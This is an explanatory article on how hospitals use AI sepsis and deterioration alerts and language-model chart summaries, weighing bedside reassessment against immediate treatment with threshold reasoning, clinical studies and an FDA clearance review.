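# AI alerts and summaries in hospital care, and the clinician's responsibility for treatment

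## What an AI alert is and who acts on it

Many hospitals run software that checks patients' electronic records and bedside monitors day and night and flags patients who may be getting worse. Each flag is a surveillance signal, and it becomes an alert when the software sends it to a particular nurse, physician or team because a score has crossed a set limit. Some hospitals also use language models, the technology behind chatbots, to write short summaries of a patient's record. Alerts and summaries both fall under clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about an individual patient. The usual rule is that a clinician should respond to such output by looking at the patient again, then decide on tests and treatment from the examination and the whole clinical picture.

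In *AI enters the exam room* (Scientific American, 2026), Adam Hart, a nurse for 14 years at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, describes a case in which that rule mattered. A few years earlier, he was helping in the emergency department and listening to the ambulance report on an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse told him to put the woman in a room at once, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart examined her and found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. He warned that her kidneys were not keeping up and that a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert. Hart refused. A physician who had overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without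 adding fluid.

This is the nurse's account. A hospital spokesperson would not comment on the case but said the hospital regards AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgment. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported failures, lists the case as *Incident 1374* (2026) and the alert's developer as unknown. Its only report of the case is the magazine's. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a trained model or a simple fixed rule produced the flag, or whether the woman had sepsis.

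Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. Under *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock 2024*, a clinician diagnoses it when a patient has a confirmed or suspected infection and their SOFA score, which grades how badly the organs are failing, rises by two or more points. Suspecting an infection is a clinical judgment, so the diagnosis never rests on the score alone. Hospitals treat sepsis with a standard set of steps called a bundle. A typical bundle includes a blood test for lactate (a sign that tissues are short of oxygen), blood cultures, antibiotics within three hours, and 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight, or about two litres for a 70-kilogram person. Hart objected to giving a large volume of fluid to a patient who might be unable to get rid of it.

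### From data to treatment

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes COMPOSER, software that produces sepsis alerts in two emergency departments of UC San Diego Health. Every hour, COMPOSER collects each patient's vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, existing illnesses and medicines, and a neural network uses them to score the risk that sepsis will begin within the next four hours. If the data differ too much from the network's training data, COMPOSER marks the case as indeterminate, which reduces false alarms.

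An alert goes out only when the score reaches a set threshold, which the San Diego team chose to give a sensitivity of 80%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the software flags, so COMPOSER should catch 80 of every 100 patients with sepsis and miss 20. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition or go on to have it. Earlier work had put this at 20.1%, or roughly four false alarms for every true one. Lowering the threshold would catch more patients but add false alarms, and raising it would do the reverse.

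Once a score passes the threshold, COMPOSER writes it into the patient's record together with the measurements that contributed most. A pop-up, which American hospitals call a best practice advisory, appears only when a nurse opens the chart. The team sent the alert to nurses because they open charts often, whereas an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at once and miss it. The nurse can answer that there is no suspicion of infection, that treatment or tests for sepsis are already under way, or that the nurse will notify the physician immediately. The last answer opens a secure chat. Nurses gave that answer to a little over half of the alerts and left about 6% unanswered.

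A nurse who answers "no infection suspected" overrides the alert. An override is a clinician's decision not to do what an alert, or the protocol attached to it, calls for. This answer silences the alert for the same patient for eight hours, and either of the other two answers silences it for twelve. The record includes the nurse's answer and the time, but none of the three answers documents that anyone examined the patient. Anyone reviewing the case has to check the ordinary notes to find out whether a clinician did a new examination.

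The division of work looks much the same in other hospitals, although the names change.

| Step | What happens | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Monitors, laboratories and staff fill the record | Nurses and laboratory staff |
| Score | A formula or trained model turns the data into a number | Vendor, or the hospital's own developers |
| Threshold | Someone fixes the score at which an alert goes out | Hospital |
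| Notification | A pop-up, text message or call goes out | Hospital, which chooses the form and the recipient |
| Receipt | Someone reads the alert and decides how urgent it is | Nurse, sometimes with the physician |
| Bedside reassessment | History, examination, vital signs, review of the record | Nurse first, then physician or rapid response team |
| Tests and treatment | Someone orders them and someone carries them out | Physician or rapid response team orders; nurse carries out |
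| Record of the decision | The response and the reason go into the chart | Nurse and physician |

San Diego's researchers built their own model, but hundreds of hospitals use one that comes with their record system, the Epic Deterioration Index. A deterioration index estimates the risk that an inpatient will soon die or need intensive care. Epic's also covers cardiac arrest and calls to the rapid response team, the critical-care staff who come to a ward patient's bedside on request. Every 15 minutes, it combines 31 measures into a score from 0 to 100. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) describes how Stanford Hospital used the index. Stanford tested Epic's formula on 6,232 of its own patients and chose 65 as the threshold. At that threshold, sensitivity and positive predictive value were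 both about 20%. The sensitivity was far lower than San Diego's, though the two hospitals were predicting different sets of events. Stanford wanted a lead time of 6 to 18 hours. Lead time is the interval between an alert and the moment when staff recognise the condition or the patient meets its definition.

The recipient may also work far from the bedside. The Colorado Sun (2023) reported that intensive-care nurses in a remote centre at UCHealth in Colorado each watch the data of as many as 500 patients. When an alert arrives, the nurse checks the chart, can look into the room through a camera, and decides whether to contact the bedside staff or activate a special team. Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, also has a central monitoring team, but policy there requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert themselves, according to Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse who spoke to Scientific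 American. Hospitals also need a plan for unanswered alerts. In *A pilot study to investigate real-time digital alerting from wearable sensors* (2022), the system reminded the ward nurse after 15 minutes without an answer and alerted the senior nurse after 30.

A case report illustrates the purpose of the reassessment. *Linezolid-Associated Lactic Acidosis Triggering a Sepsis Alert* (2025) describes a patient whose lactate rose as a side effect of the antibiotic linezolid, and the rise set off a sepsis alert. The lactate measurement was correct, and the explanation for it was in the patient's medication list.

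### Four ways of tying an alert to action

A hospital can require a great deal of action in response to a score, or it can simply display the score. On the general wards of Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, the record system calculates an early warning score from blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and level of consciousness whenever a nurse enters new readings. *Automated alert and activation of medical emergency team using early warning score* (Na, Ko and colleagues, 2021) reports that ward staff see this score only as a colour in the patient list, from green for 0 to 2 up to red for 7 or more. They receive no message, and they decide whether to look at the list, whether to visit the patient and what to do there. A red entry therefore doesn't help a patient while the nurse is away from the screen. *Be-SNAP* (2025), Belgium's national sepsis action plan, argues instead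 that crossing a threshold must trigger standard actions, including timely bedside evaluation by trained staff.

When the index reaches 65, Stanford's alert goes to both the nurse and the physician, with instructions to hold a short structured meeting, go through a checklist of possible reasons for the patient's decline, and consider preventive measures. Gallo and colleagues note that "no specific action was required", so the clinicians decide what to do after reassessing the patient.

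*Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence* (2026), an economic model of an intensive-care alert in Korea, gives the fullest written account of this arrangement. Lee, Won and colleagues assume that an alert prompts a review of the record and a reassessment at the bedside, that a false alarm leads to no automatic intervention, and that clinicians keep final responsibility and document their response. They also assume that the hospital watches for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and search less for evidence against it. The model depends on these assumptions, but nobody observed staff behaving this way. One of the paper's listed affiliations is AITRICS, the company that makes the alert.

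An alert can also summon a team. In Seoul, a score of 7 or more sends a text message to the medical emergency team, the hospital's rapid response team, which aims to arrive within 10 minutes and finish its assessment within 30. Ward staff can still telephone the team themselves, but they no longer decide whether a patient with a score that high needs it. The team decides which tests and treatment to order, and it may give only advice. It did so for 37.5% of these patients after automatic calls began, up from 13.4%.

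Protocol orders leave the clinician the least room for judgment. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Emergency department nurse-led systematic nursing model for septic shock*, describe a system in Wenzhou, China, that uses fixed rules rather than AI but shows clearly how such orders work. After an alert, the nurse must make a first assessment within five minutes, and the core of a sepsis team comes to the bedside within fifteen. Staff record when the alarm arrived, when the nurse finished the assessment and when the physician was told. A checklist then requires blood for lactate within 15 minutes, cultures within 30, antibiotics within the hour, and fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure if the patient meets the criteria. The nurse gives the fluids and those drugs under a physician's order, and both sign the list. The physician therefore still decides, but under time limits. Under the study's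 definition of adherence, withholding the full volume of fluid from a patient with low blood pressure would count as a lapse, even if the physician had a good reason.

Hospitals can slow the sequence from alert to treatment by requiring a physician's review. *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar* (2026) describes a children's sepsis alert handled this way. The nurse informs a physician, who reviews the record and enters on a form whether sepsis is ruled out. The physician orders the treatment set only if it is indicated.

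By Hart's account, his case belongs with the protocol orders. The instruction to give fluids came before the examination, so he had to use what he found at the bedside to overturn a decision already made. In refusing, he overrode the charge nurse as much as the software. The physician became involved by chance, after overhearing the quarrel. The spokesperson's phrase about supporting judgment fits an alert that prompts reassessment, and it may well describe hospital policy accurately, but the charge nurse treated the flag as sufficient grounds for treatment.

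The wording of an alert may not show which arrangement applies. *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* (2026), a review of a widely used score based on vital signs, describes a system whose message contained only the score and the bed number. Nurses and physicians had learned the expected response in training. To find out what such an alert obliges anyone to do, one has to read the hospital's policy and ask staff how they understand it.

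### How an AI summary differs

Clinicians usually open a summary because they already plan to see the patient, and it influences them before they do by determining what they read first. Unlike an alert, a summary has no threshold and does not notify anyone.

Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, had ten physicians at UC San Diego try Epic's summary tool on recent patient records. The tool condenses a subset of the notes, such as discharge summaries and emergency physicians' notes. The physicians liked many of the results, but they complained 46 times of missing information and 5 times of invented or wrong information. One summary left out that the patient was having tests for a kidney transplant. The physicians tried the tool in 2024, when it used an early version of GPT-4 that could take in only a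 small amount of text. Newer models accept far more, but that would not necessarily have prevented this omission, because the transplant was in one of the notes the tool had processed.

When an AI summary omits something, the clinician has no statement to check against the chart, as they would with an error. Kahl and colleagues therefore recommend treating the summary as a starting point when time is short and never as a replacement for reading the record. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* (2026), a narrative review, gives an allergy and an earlier treatment failure as examples of what a fluent summary may omit, and recommends that summaries name their source documents and dates. Omissions also leave no trace like the override that can appear in the record when a clinician rejects an alert. Even a complete and accurate summary involves choices about length,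 order and tone, which the researcher Goodman said could all affect how clinicians interpret a case and what they decide, according to the trade publication EHRIntelligence.

San Diego has since combined the two technologies. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system for early sepsis prediction*, Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) gave COMPOSER two thresholds. If a patient's score is above 0.75, COMPOSER sends an alert as before. If the score is between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model searches the patient's notes for signs and symptoms, and a calculator uses them to rank sepsis against conditions that resemble it. The alert then goes out only if severe sepsis is among the five most likely diagnoses and the language model also finds grounds to suspect a bacterial infection. In six weeks of use in 2024, this raised the positive predictive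 value from 25.1% to 58.2% with no loss of sensitivity. The nurse still receives alerts in the chart, but for borderline patients, whether an alert appears now depends on what colleagues have written in the notes by then and what the language model extracts from them.

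## The reasoning for examining the patient before treating

Whether an alert is enough to act on depends on the action. A bedside visit takes a few minutes, but antibiotics and two litres of fluid can injure a patient who needed neither, so a clinician should be more certain before ordering them. The physicians Pauker and Kassirer expressed this reasoning as a formula. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* dates their first version to 1975. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), they extended it to the choice between treating at once and testing first.

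### How sure a clinician has to be

Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. B is the benefit of treatment to a patient who has it, meaning how much better off that patient is with treatment than without. H is the harm of treatment to a patient who does not have it. Both need the same unit, such as deaths or years of life. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation by comparing the expected result of treating with that of holding back. Among patients who look alike, a share p will gain B from treatment and the remaining 1 − p will lose H. Treating does more good than harm when

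p × B > (1 − p) × H

Adding p × H to both sides gives p × (H + B) > H, and therefore

p > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. If harm and benefit are equal, it is 50%. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives examples of a low and a high threshold. Malaria can kill quickly, so a clinician may treat it even when it is not very probable. Chemotherapy is so toxic that a clinician wants to be nearly certain of cancer before starting it.

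The same formula covers a visit to the bedside. The ratios of benefit to harm used here are invented for illustration. Suppose that finding a deteriorating patient does 49 times as much good as a wasted visit does harm. The threshold for a visit is then 1 / (1 + 49), or 2%. Suppose also that broad treatment, meaning antibiotics and a large volume of fluid, helps an infected patient four times as much as it harms an uninfected one. The threshold for treatment is then 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. Now take an alert with a positive predictive value of 14.5%, a figure from an accuracy study in a later section. Before anyone has seen the patient, 14.5% is the best estimate of p. This is well above the threshold for a visit but below the threshold for treatment.

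Out of 1,000 such alerts, 145 are true and 855 are false. Treating all 1,000 patients would produce 145 × 4 = 580 units of benefit and 855 units of harm. Visiting all of them would produce 7,105 units of benefit and 855 wasted visits.

Mitchell, the intensive care nurse in Modesto, told Scientific American that about half of the central team's alerts were false, and that checking each one took nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. On a short-staffed ward, H for a visit could be much larger than in this example.

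### What the examination adds

A clinician who examines the patient can revise the 14.5% probability. The usual tool is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common a finding is among patients with the condition as among patients without it. A finding with a ratio above 1 raises the probability, and one with a ratio below 1 lowers it. UVA EM Journal Club's *Likelihood ratios* gives a ratio of 7.1 for a heart attack when chest pain spreads to both arms. In *Simplifying Likelihood Ratios*, McGee (2002) calls these ratios one of the best measures of diagnostic accuracy but says clinicians seldom use them, because they apply to odds and clinicians think in probabilities.

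Odds are the probability of having the condition divided by the probability of not having it. A probability of 14.5% gives odds of 0.145 / 0.855, or about 0.17. Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. Suppose the nurse finds that the patient is newly confused and has mottled skin, and these findings together have a ratio of 5. The odds rise to 0.85, a probability of about 46%, which is above the 20% threshold for treatment, so treatment is justified. If the patient is instead alert, comfortable and eating lunch, and these findings together have a ratio of 0.3, the odds fall to 0.05 and the probability to about 5%. Treatment would then do more harm than good on average, but 5% is still above the 2% threshold for a visit, so someone should come back later.

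These two ratios, also invented, imply that the examination detects 74% of true cases and rules out 85% of false ones. Its effect on 1,000 alerts can be compared with that of the two simpler policies.

| Policy after 1,000 alerts | Patients with the condition treated | Patients without it treated | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everybody | 145 | 855 | −275 |
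| Examine, then treat if the findings point to the condition | 108 | 127 | +305 |

Examining first comes out best here, though it leaves 37 patients with the condition untreated for the time being.

Pauker and Kassirer's 1980 paper generalises this comparison with two thresholds. Below the lower one, a clinician should neither test nor treat, because the disease would be too unlikely to treat even after a positive result. Above the upper one, the clinician should treat without testing, because the disease would be likely enough to treat even after a negative result. Testing makes sense only between the two. With the invented values, and if examining the patient has no downside, the examination can change the treatment decision when p is between about 5% and 45%. A visit is still worth making below 5% because it can reveal problems other than the one in the alert. The range matters for alerts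 somewhat better than the one in the example. COMPOSER's 20.1% in San Diego would be just above the 20% threshold, so treating every flagged patient would be very slightly better than treating none, but examining them first would be much better than either.

Multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio is valid only if the finding is new information, and often it is not. COMPOSER has already used the patient's temperature and heart rate in its score, so a nurse who finds a fever and treats it as further evidence of sepsis is counting the same fever twice. Suppose the ratio of 5 came from a fever with a ratio of 2.5 and new confusion with a ratio of 2. If the software had already used the fever, only the confusion should count, and the probability rises to about 25% rather than 46%. Repeating a measurement is still useful when the first one may have been wrong or the patient has had time to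 change. Otherwise, the examination helps most when the clinician looks for things the software had no access to.

### Facts, harms and wishes outside the score

Ziad Obermeyer, who studies medical algorithms at Berkeley, told Scientific American that models will never have all the information a clinician has, such as how patients answer questions and how they walk. Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health, made a similar point about a chest sensor that her unit tried. Managers had said it could help detect brain bleeds early. The first signs of a bleed can be slurred speech, poor balance or difficulty waking the patient, but the sensor measured only heart rate, temperature and breathing.

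Clinicians see more than the record contains, but they may not judge it well. In a study of feverish children, *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, a clinician's sense of reassurance helped to rule out serious bacterial infection, but a sense of alarm alone did not predict it. If the same is true of adults, examining the patient is more useful for dismissing false alerts than for confirming true ones.

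Cancelling false alerts is worthwhile because the treatment can do harm. Watkins, a physician writing for other clinicians, lists antibiotic resistance, *Clostridioides difficile* infection of the bowel, organ damage and allergic reactions. Michigan Medicine's *Surviving sepsis* adds that antibiotics aimed at all types of bacteria destroy the gut's normal bacteria, and that the university's own studies link them to higher mortality. Starting antibiotics at once and planning to stop them if the tests come back negative may not avoid most of this harm, because patients often stay on them for days. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2021), in *Likelihood of Bacterial Infection in Patients Treated with Broad-Spectrum Intravenous Antibiotics*, reviewed emergency patients who had been started on these drugs. Half of those who turned out to be unlikely to have a bacterial infection took antibiotics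 for at least 7 days. Among patients who definitely had none, the median was 3 days.

Many other illnesses can look like sepsis. Among the same patients, Shappell's team found a viral infection in 28% of those with unlikely or no bacterial infection, too much fluid or a heart problem in 9%, the effects of a drug in 9%, and too little fluid in 7%. Extra fluid would help the last group and could harm the patients who already had too much. An alert for "possible sepsis" does not distinguish between these patients, and a protocol that treats them all alike will be wrong for some. The wrong label can also delay the right diagnosis, a risk that Ian Barbash, an intensive care physician in Pittsburgh, raises in an interview with Boyles in *Time To Revisit Antibiotics For All Suspected Sepsis Cases?*. But all of Shappell's patients had already been through an emergency department, where clinicians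 chose the antibiotics, so an examination does not prevent needless treatment by itself.

Barbash's study comes close to showing a treatment threshold in real data. The American Thoracic Society's *Not All Patients with Suspected Sepsis May Benefit from Early Antibiotics* (2020) reports that his team used statistical models and the records of 58,413 emergency patients with suspected infection to estimate each patient's probability of infection and of death. Boyles gives the figures for patients with a 10% predicted risk of dying. Early antibiotics were associated with a death rate 1 percentage point higher when infection was 20% likely and 0.8 points lower when it was 60% likely, though the second difference could have been chance.

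Barbash himself doubts that the antibiotics caused the harm. He thinks physicians probably gave them early to patients who looked sicker, and "physician worry" is not in the data. If he is right, the study is weak evidence about antibiotics but good evidence for the argument about missing facts, because the physicians had noticed a danger that the models' data did not include.

The threshold also depends on what the patient wants. Sinclair, Cook and colleagues show that clinicians' and patients' values help determine the minimum risk at which treatment is justified. Djulbegovic and colleagues represent these values in the formula as a weight on the harms of treatment. If a patient minds side effects twice as much as the invented example assumes, H doubles from 1 to 2. Infected patients suffer side effects too, so B falls from 4 to 3, and the threshold rises from 20% to 40%. A clinician learns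 these preferences by asking the patient, or the family if the patient is too ill to answer.

### The case for treating on the alert

The reasoning so far leaves out the time an examination takes, and that delay may harm a patient with sepsis. NHS England's *NHS aims to prevent one in four sepsis deaths* says the risk of death rises by up to 8% for every hour treatment is delayed. ContagionLive (2025) reports a study of 872 patients in which the odds of death rose by 6% per hour without antibiotics, whether the patients were mildly or severely ill. The Hospitalist describes a larger study at a single centre, where 5,510 patients, or 7.4% of those with suspected sepsis, went into septic shock, the stage at which blood pressure fails. The risk rose with every hour without antibiotics, even when the first symptoms were vague or mild. Delay may therefore harm even a patient who seems well enough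 to wait.

Clinicians also miss patients who need treatment. Gever (2010) reports that in a large Australian emergency department, up to a third of feverish children with bacterial infections received no antibiotics, while 20% of those without such infections were given them. The researchers thought that an algorithm using standard test results could do better. Clinicians' alertness also varies with the time of day, while software works the same way at any hour. Tran describes a study in which the chance of prompt treatment after sepsis began varied fourfold over the day and was lowest at 6 a.m. The study found no link between the slow hours and mortality, which weakens the inference that the delays caused deaths.

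Even a careful clinician may demand too much certainty before treating. In *A Quantitative Study of Decision Thresholds for Initiation of Antibiotics*, Taylor, Weissman and colleagues (2023) gave 153 clinicians eight case histories that unfolded hour by hour and asked when they would start antibiotics. A prediction model estimated the probability of infection at each hour. On average, the clinicians started when the model's estimate was 69%. The figure was 55% for the sickest patients and 84% for the least sick. In the invented example, findings that raise the probability to 46% justify treatment, but clinicians like these would usually have waited. If the right threshold is near 20%, making treatment wait for their decision would leave many infected patients untreated. However, nobody has shown that the invented 20% is correct, and the clinicians' own estimates when they chose to treat could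 have been higher or lower than the model's.

By the argument from accuracy, an examination above the upper threshold cannot change the decision to treat, so it can only delay treatment. San Diego's combined system, which includes a language model, reached a positive predictive value of 58.2%. The invented values put the upper threshold at 45%, so the formula implies that every patient the system flags should be treated immediately. On this reasoning, clinicians should examine the patient first only when alerts are of middling accuracy, and the rule should lapse as alerts improve.

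One reply is that such an alert may accurately predict an event other than the one the treatment decision depends on. Developers usually train sepsis models to predict when a patient will meet a formal definition of sepsis. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues showed clinicians real cases and asked when antibiotics should start. On average, the clinicians chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition. So 58.2% is the chance that the patient has or will have sepsis as defined, but the formula uses the chance that the patient will benefit from this treatment now. Some flagged patients may already be on antibiotics. A test that directly estimates the probability of bacterial infection would fit the formula better. *Clinical validation of an AI-based blood testing device for diagnosis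 and prognosis* describes one that scores bacterial infection and severity separately, and suggests building decision support with treatment thresholds that vary with the context. However, a clinician has to order that test, so it does not run in the background like an alert.

An alert's accuracy is also a weaker reason to treat immediately when a quick, decisive test exists. Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus (2026), in *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, review software that detects dangerously high potassium from a heart tracing. They recommend using its alert to move the patient up the queue for a blood test, not to replace the potassium measurement or clinical judgment. Sepsis has no equivalent test, so there is less to gain from waiting for results.

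An extra step before treatment may not change the treatment. In the PRONTO trial, 20 emergency departments in England and Wales randomly assigned 7,667 adults with suspected sepsis to usual care or to a rapid test for procalcitonin, a substance in the blood that tends to rise in bacterial infection. Clinicians could follow or override the guidance that came with the result. According to epocrates' *Procalcitonin-guided triage in the ED may lower mortality* (2026), 48.4% of patients in the test group and 48.2% in the usual-care group had started intravenous antibiotics by three hours. The test may still have lowered mortality, so clinicians perhaps used the result for something else. Anyone who defends examining first has to show that the examination changes treatment.

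How much an examination delays treatment depends on how the hospital organises the work. End Sepsis (2026), a group that campaigns for rapid treatment, summarises a study of why some doctors treat sepsis faster than others. The faster doctors ran tasks in parallel, brought nurses in early and chased up delays at the pharmacy, and they gave no more unnecessary antibiotics than their colleagues. Malcom, in *Antibiotic use and sepsis make recent improvements*, likewise reports that faster treatment across 152 hospitals did not lead to antibiotic overuse. End Sepsis uses such results to answer people who fear strict time limits. The results support examining the patient first just as much, because doctors who can do so while a nurse draws blood and the pharmacy prepares the drug gain little by skipping the examination.

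Tan Tock Seng Hospital in Singapore began treating sepsis faster while keeping the doctor's review. Nurses there use a structured assessment to look for early signs of sepsis, then call a doctor, who sees the patient before antibiotics start. The Straits Times' *TTSH launches new initiative to tackle sepsis* reports that the median time to antibiotics fell from 220 minutes before the scheme to 114 minutes after it. These are the hospital's own figures, and there was no comparison group.

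### How shock changes the calculation

In septic shock, treatment helps more and delay does more harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that treatment helps an infected patient in shock 19 times as much as it harms an uninfected one. The threshold drops from 20% to 5%, so an alert that indicates a 14.5% probability of infection is now above it. The upper threshold also drops, from 45% to just under 15%. Examining first is then barely better than treating everybody, and a delay that lost little more than 1% of the benefit would make it worse. The same alert, with the same accuracy, is therefore a reason to examine one patient first and to treat another immediately.

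A large study supports the idea that urgency differs this much. HealthDay's *NEWS2 Scores Can ID Patients With Suspected Sepsis Needing Timely Treatment* (2026) reports that Chanu Rhee and colleagues analysed 99,667 admissions for suspected infection at nine hospitals. They graded patients using the vital-sign score NEWS2 combined with laboratory results.

| Patients | Rise in hospital mortality for each hour before antibiotics |
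|---|---|
| In shock | 1.5 percentage points |
| Not in shock, score of 7 or more | 0.4 percentage points |
| Score below 7 | No association |

If the delay causes these differences and they build up evenly over time, an examination that holds up antibiotics for 15 minutes would lead to about 4 more deaths per 1,000 patients in shock, about 1 more per 1,000 in the middle group, and no detectable increase in the last group. Rhee concludes that clinicians can take more time over lower-risk patients. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* supports this conclusion for patients with only possible sepsis and a low risk of shock, whose mortality was similar whether antibiotics came early or late. Patients with probable sepsis did better with antibiotics in the first hour, even if their risk of shock was low.

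This conflicts with the two studies that found harm from delay in milder illness. All of them are observational, and the bias can run in either direction. Physicians treat the sickest patients first, which makes early treatment look worse than it is. But patients with puzzling symptoms wait longest and may die of whatever made their symptoms puzzling, which exaggerates the harm of delay. Rhee's study deserves more weight because it is far larger than the one with 872 patients and its gradient from shock to milder illness matches what the threshold model would predict, but it does not settle the question. Factors other than shock also change the benefit. Healio's *Patients with metastatic cancer, shock benefit from earlier sepsis antibiotics* (2024) describes a study of 273,255 patients in which those with metastatic cancer gained at least as much from early antibiotics as those in shock.

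The 2026 international guidelines also allow this distinction. An expert in CHEST Physician's *Updated sepsis guidelines balance rapid treatment initiation, antibiotic stewardship* says clinicians may test and reassess first when there is a reasonable chance that the patient does not have sepsis.

Shock does not lower the threshold for every treatment in the bundle equally, because each treatment has its own H and B. The evidence above on delay concerns antibiotics. For Hart's patient, the dialysis catheter meant a higher H for the fluid, whereas a single dose of antibiotic would probably have carried little risk. Seeing the catheter took moments. Even without time for a full examination, a clinician can start the antibiotics and look for reasons to withhold the fluid.

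### Which facts would decide between the two sides

Both sides can accept the formula and still disagree about the numbers that go into it. One is the alert's positive predictive value among patients whom staff have not already begun to treat, because the others gain nothing from an automatic order. Researchers have to measure this value separately for patients with and without shock. The other is how much the examination changes the probability of infection after an alert. Researchers could measure this by asking clinicians to record their bedside findings for every flagged patient and having other physicians, who have seen neither the alert nor those findings, decide later who was infected. If the findings' likelihood ratios were close to 1, the case for examining first would rest on safety checks, such as looking for a dialysis catheter.

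The sides also need better estimates of the harm that needless antibiotics and fluids do to patients (H), which sets every threshold, and of how many minutes the examination delays treatment. They also need to know how clinicians act on their findings. An examination that raises the probability to 46% saves nobody if the clinician waits for 69% before treating. Experiments should test whether clinicians judge independently once they have seen an alert.

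A trial could test this reasoning as a whole. Hospitals would randomly assign each alert either to release an antibiotic order immediately, which a physician could cancel, or to call a clinician, who would have to examine the patient before ordering anything. The researchers would count deaths, days of unnecessary antibiotics and cases of fluid overload. They would report results for patients in shock separately, because an average over all patients could hide a benefit in one group and a harm in the other.

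## What regulators, product labels and treatment guidelines require

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some hospital software. Its requirements for sepsis software resemble the usual rule for alerts, but they bind the manufacturer and mainly concern testing and labelling. On 30 April, the FDA (2026) cleared one such product for sale, the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device. Researchers have studied the company's system in hospitals under the name TREWS.

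The software monitors adults from arrival in the emergency department to the end of their hospital stay. It recalculates within an hour of new data and displays the flag "Sepsis Risk High" in the record of a patient who seems to have sepsis or be at risk of it within 24 hours. Clinicians can open the flag to see which factors may have contributed to it.

Under the indications for use, clinicians are to use the software "in conjunction with clinical assessments and other laboratory data", and not "as the sole basis" for deciding whether a patient has sepsis or is at risk of it. Both phrases concern diagnosis, and the indications do not mention antibiotics or fluids or set a deadline for seeing the patient. They also do not require a new assessment, so a hospital could argue that a triage nurse's notes from an hour before the flag were enough. A hospital that wants a bedside visit after every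 flag must require one in its own policy.

The software uses 115 items from the record, including earlier illnesses, the complaint that brought the patient in, laboratory results, vital signs, procedures, medicines and requests for specialist advice. Some of these result from decisions clinicians have already made. For example, an antibiotic on the medication list usually means that someone suspects an infection, so if the software counts it, the flag partly reflects the staff's suspicion.

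Bayesian Health has not validated the software in children, patients on labour or maternity units, patients who had surgery in the previous 90 minutes, or trauma patients who are not yet stable. Of these groups, the indications exclude only children. A hospital could therefore run the software on a labour ward, and a clinician who sees a flag there needs to know that the company has not validated it for these patients.

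### What the clearance study measured

The company tested the software on 7,732 emergency visits and admissions at four American hospitals. A computer first screened out the patients who clearly did not have sepsis. Physicians then judged the remaining cases and checked a sample of those screened out. They found 233 cases of sepsis, about 3% of the total.

The study's target, set in advance, was for the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to exceed 80% for both sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without sepsis whom the software did not flag). Specificity met the target at 89.5%, but sensitivity missed it at 79.4% (95% confidence interval 74.2% to 84.6%). The FDA still cleared the product based on "the totality of device performance", which included the accuracy of individual flags.

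That accuracy was low. Only 221 of the 1,895 flags, or 11.7%, appeared within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis. The figure is higher when counted by hospital stay, because one patient can set off several flags. The software flagged 185 stays with sepsis at about the right time and 784 stays without sepsis, so roughly one flagged stay in five involved sepsis. By the invented thresholds used earlier, either figure is more than enough to justify visiting the patient, but neither is a good reason to start treatment before the visit.

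The sensitivity figure is weak evidence of early warning, because a flag counted as correct even if it appeared after sepsis had begun. The company's published summary does not include a lead time or the number of patients staff were already treating. The company found no statistically significant differences by race, gender, age or ethnicity, but with only 233 cases of sepsis it could have missed large ones.

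### A score for patients whom clinicians already suspect

Bayesian Health did not have to show that its flag improves care, because it used the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market (the predicate). The predicate was Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, which the FDA (2024) had authorised as the first product of its type.

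| | Sepsis ImmunoScore | Bayesian Health's flag |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults in whom a clinician suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture | Adults in acute care, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis |
| Timing | One prediction | Continuous monitoring |
| Inputs | Up to 22, including blood markers of sepsis | 115 items from the record |
| Output | A score and one of four risk categories | "Sepsis Risk High" |
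| Settings or patients without validation | Intensive care, labour and delivery | Children, labour and maternity, recent surgery, unstable trauma |

ImmunoScore calculates a score only after a clinician suspects that the patient has sepsis. It does not send alerts, according to Fierce Biotech's *Prenosis nabs de novo nod for AI-powered sepsis risk tool*. Bayesian Health's flag, by contrast, can reach a clinician who has not considered sepsis.

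The FDA accepted that this difference raises no new questions of safety or effectiveness. It reasonably compared the accuracy of the two products after allowing for how rare sepsis is among all emergency patients. But both labels carry almost the same warning, and following it requires more of the clinician when a flag is unexpected. A clinician who has ordered a blood culture has usually just assessed the patient for infection. After an unexpected flag, the clinical assessment that the label relies on may not have happened yet.

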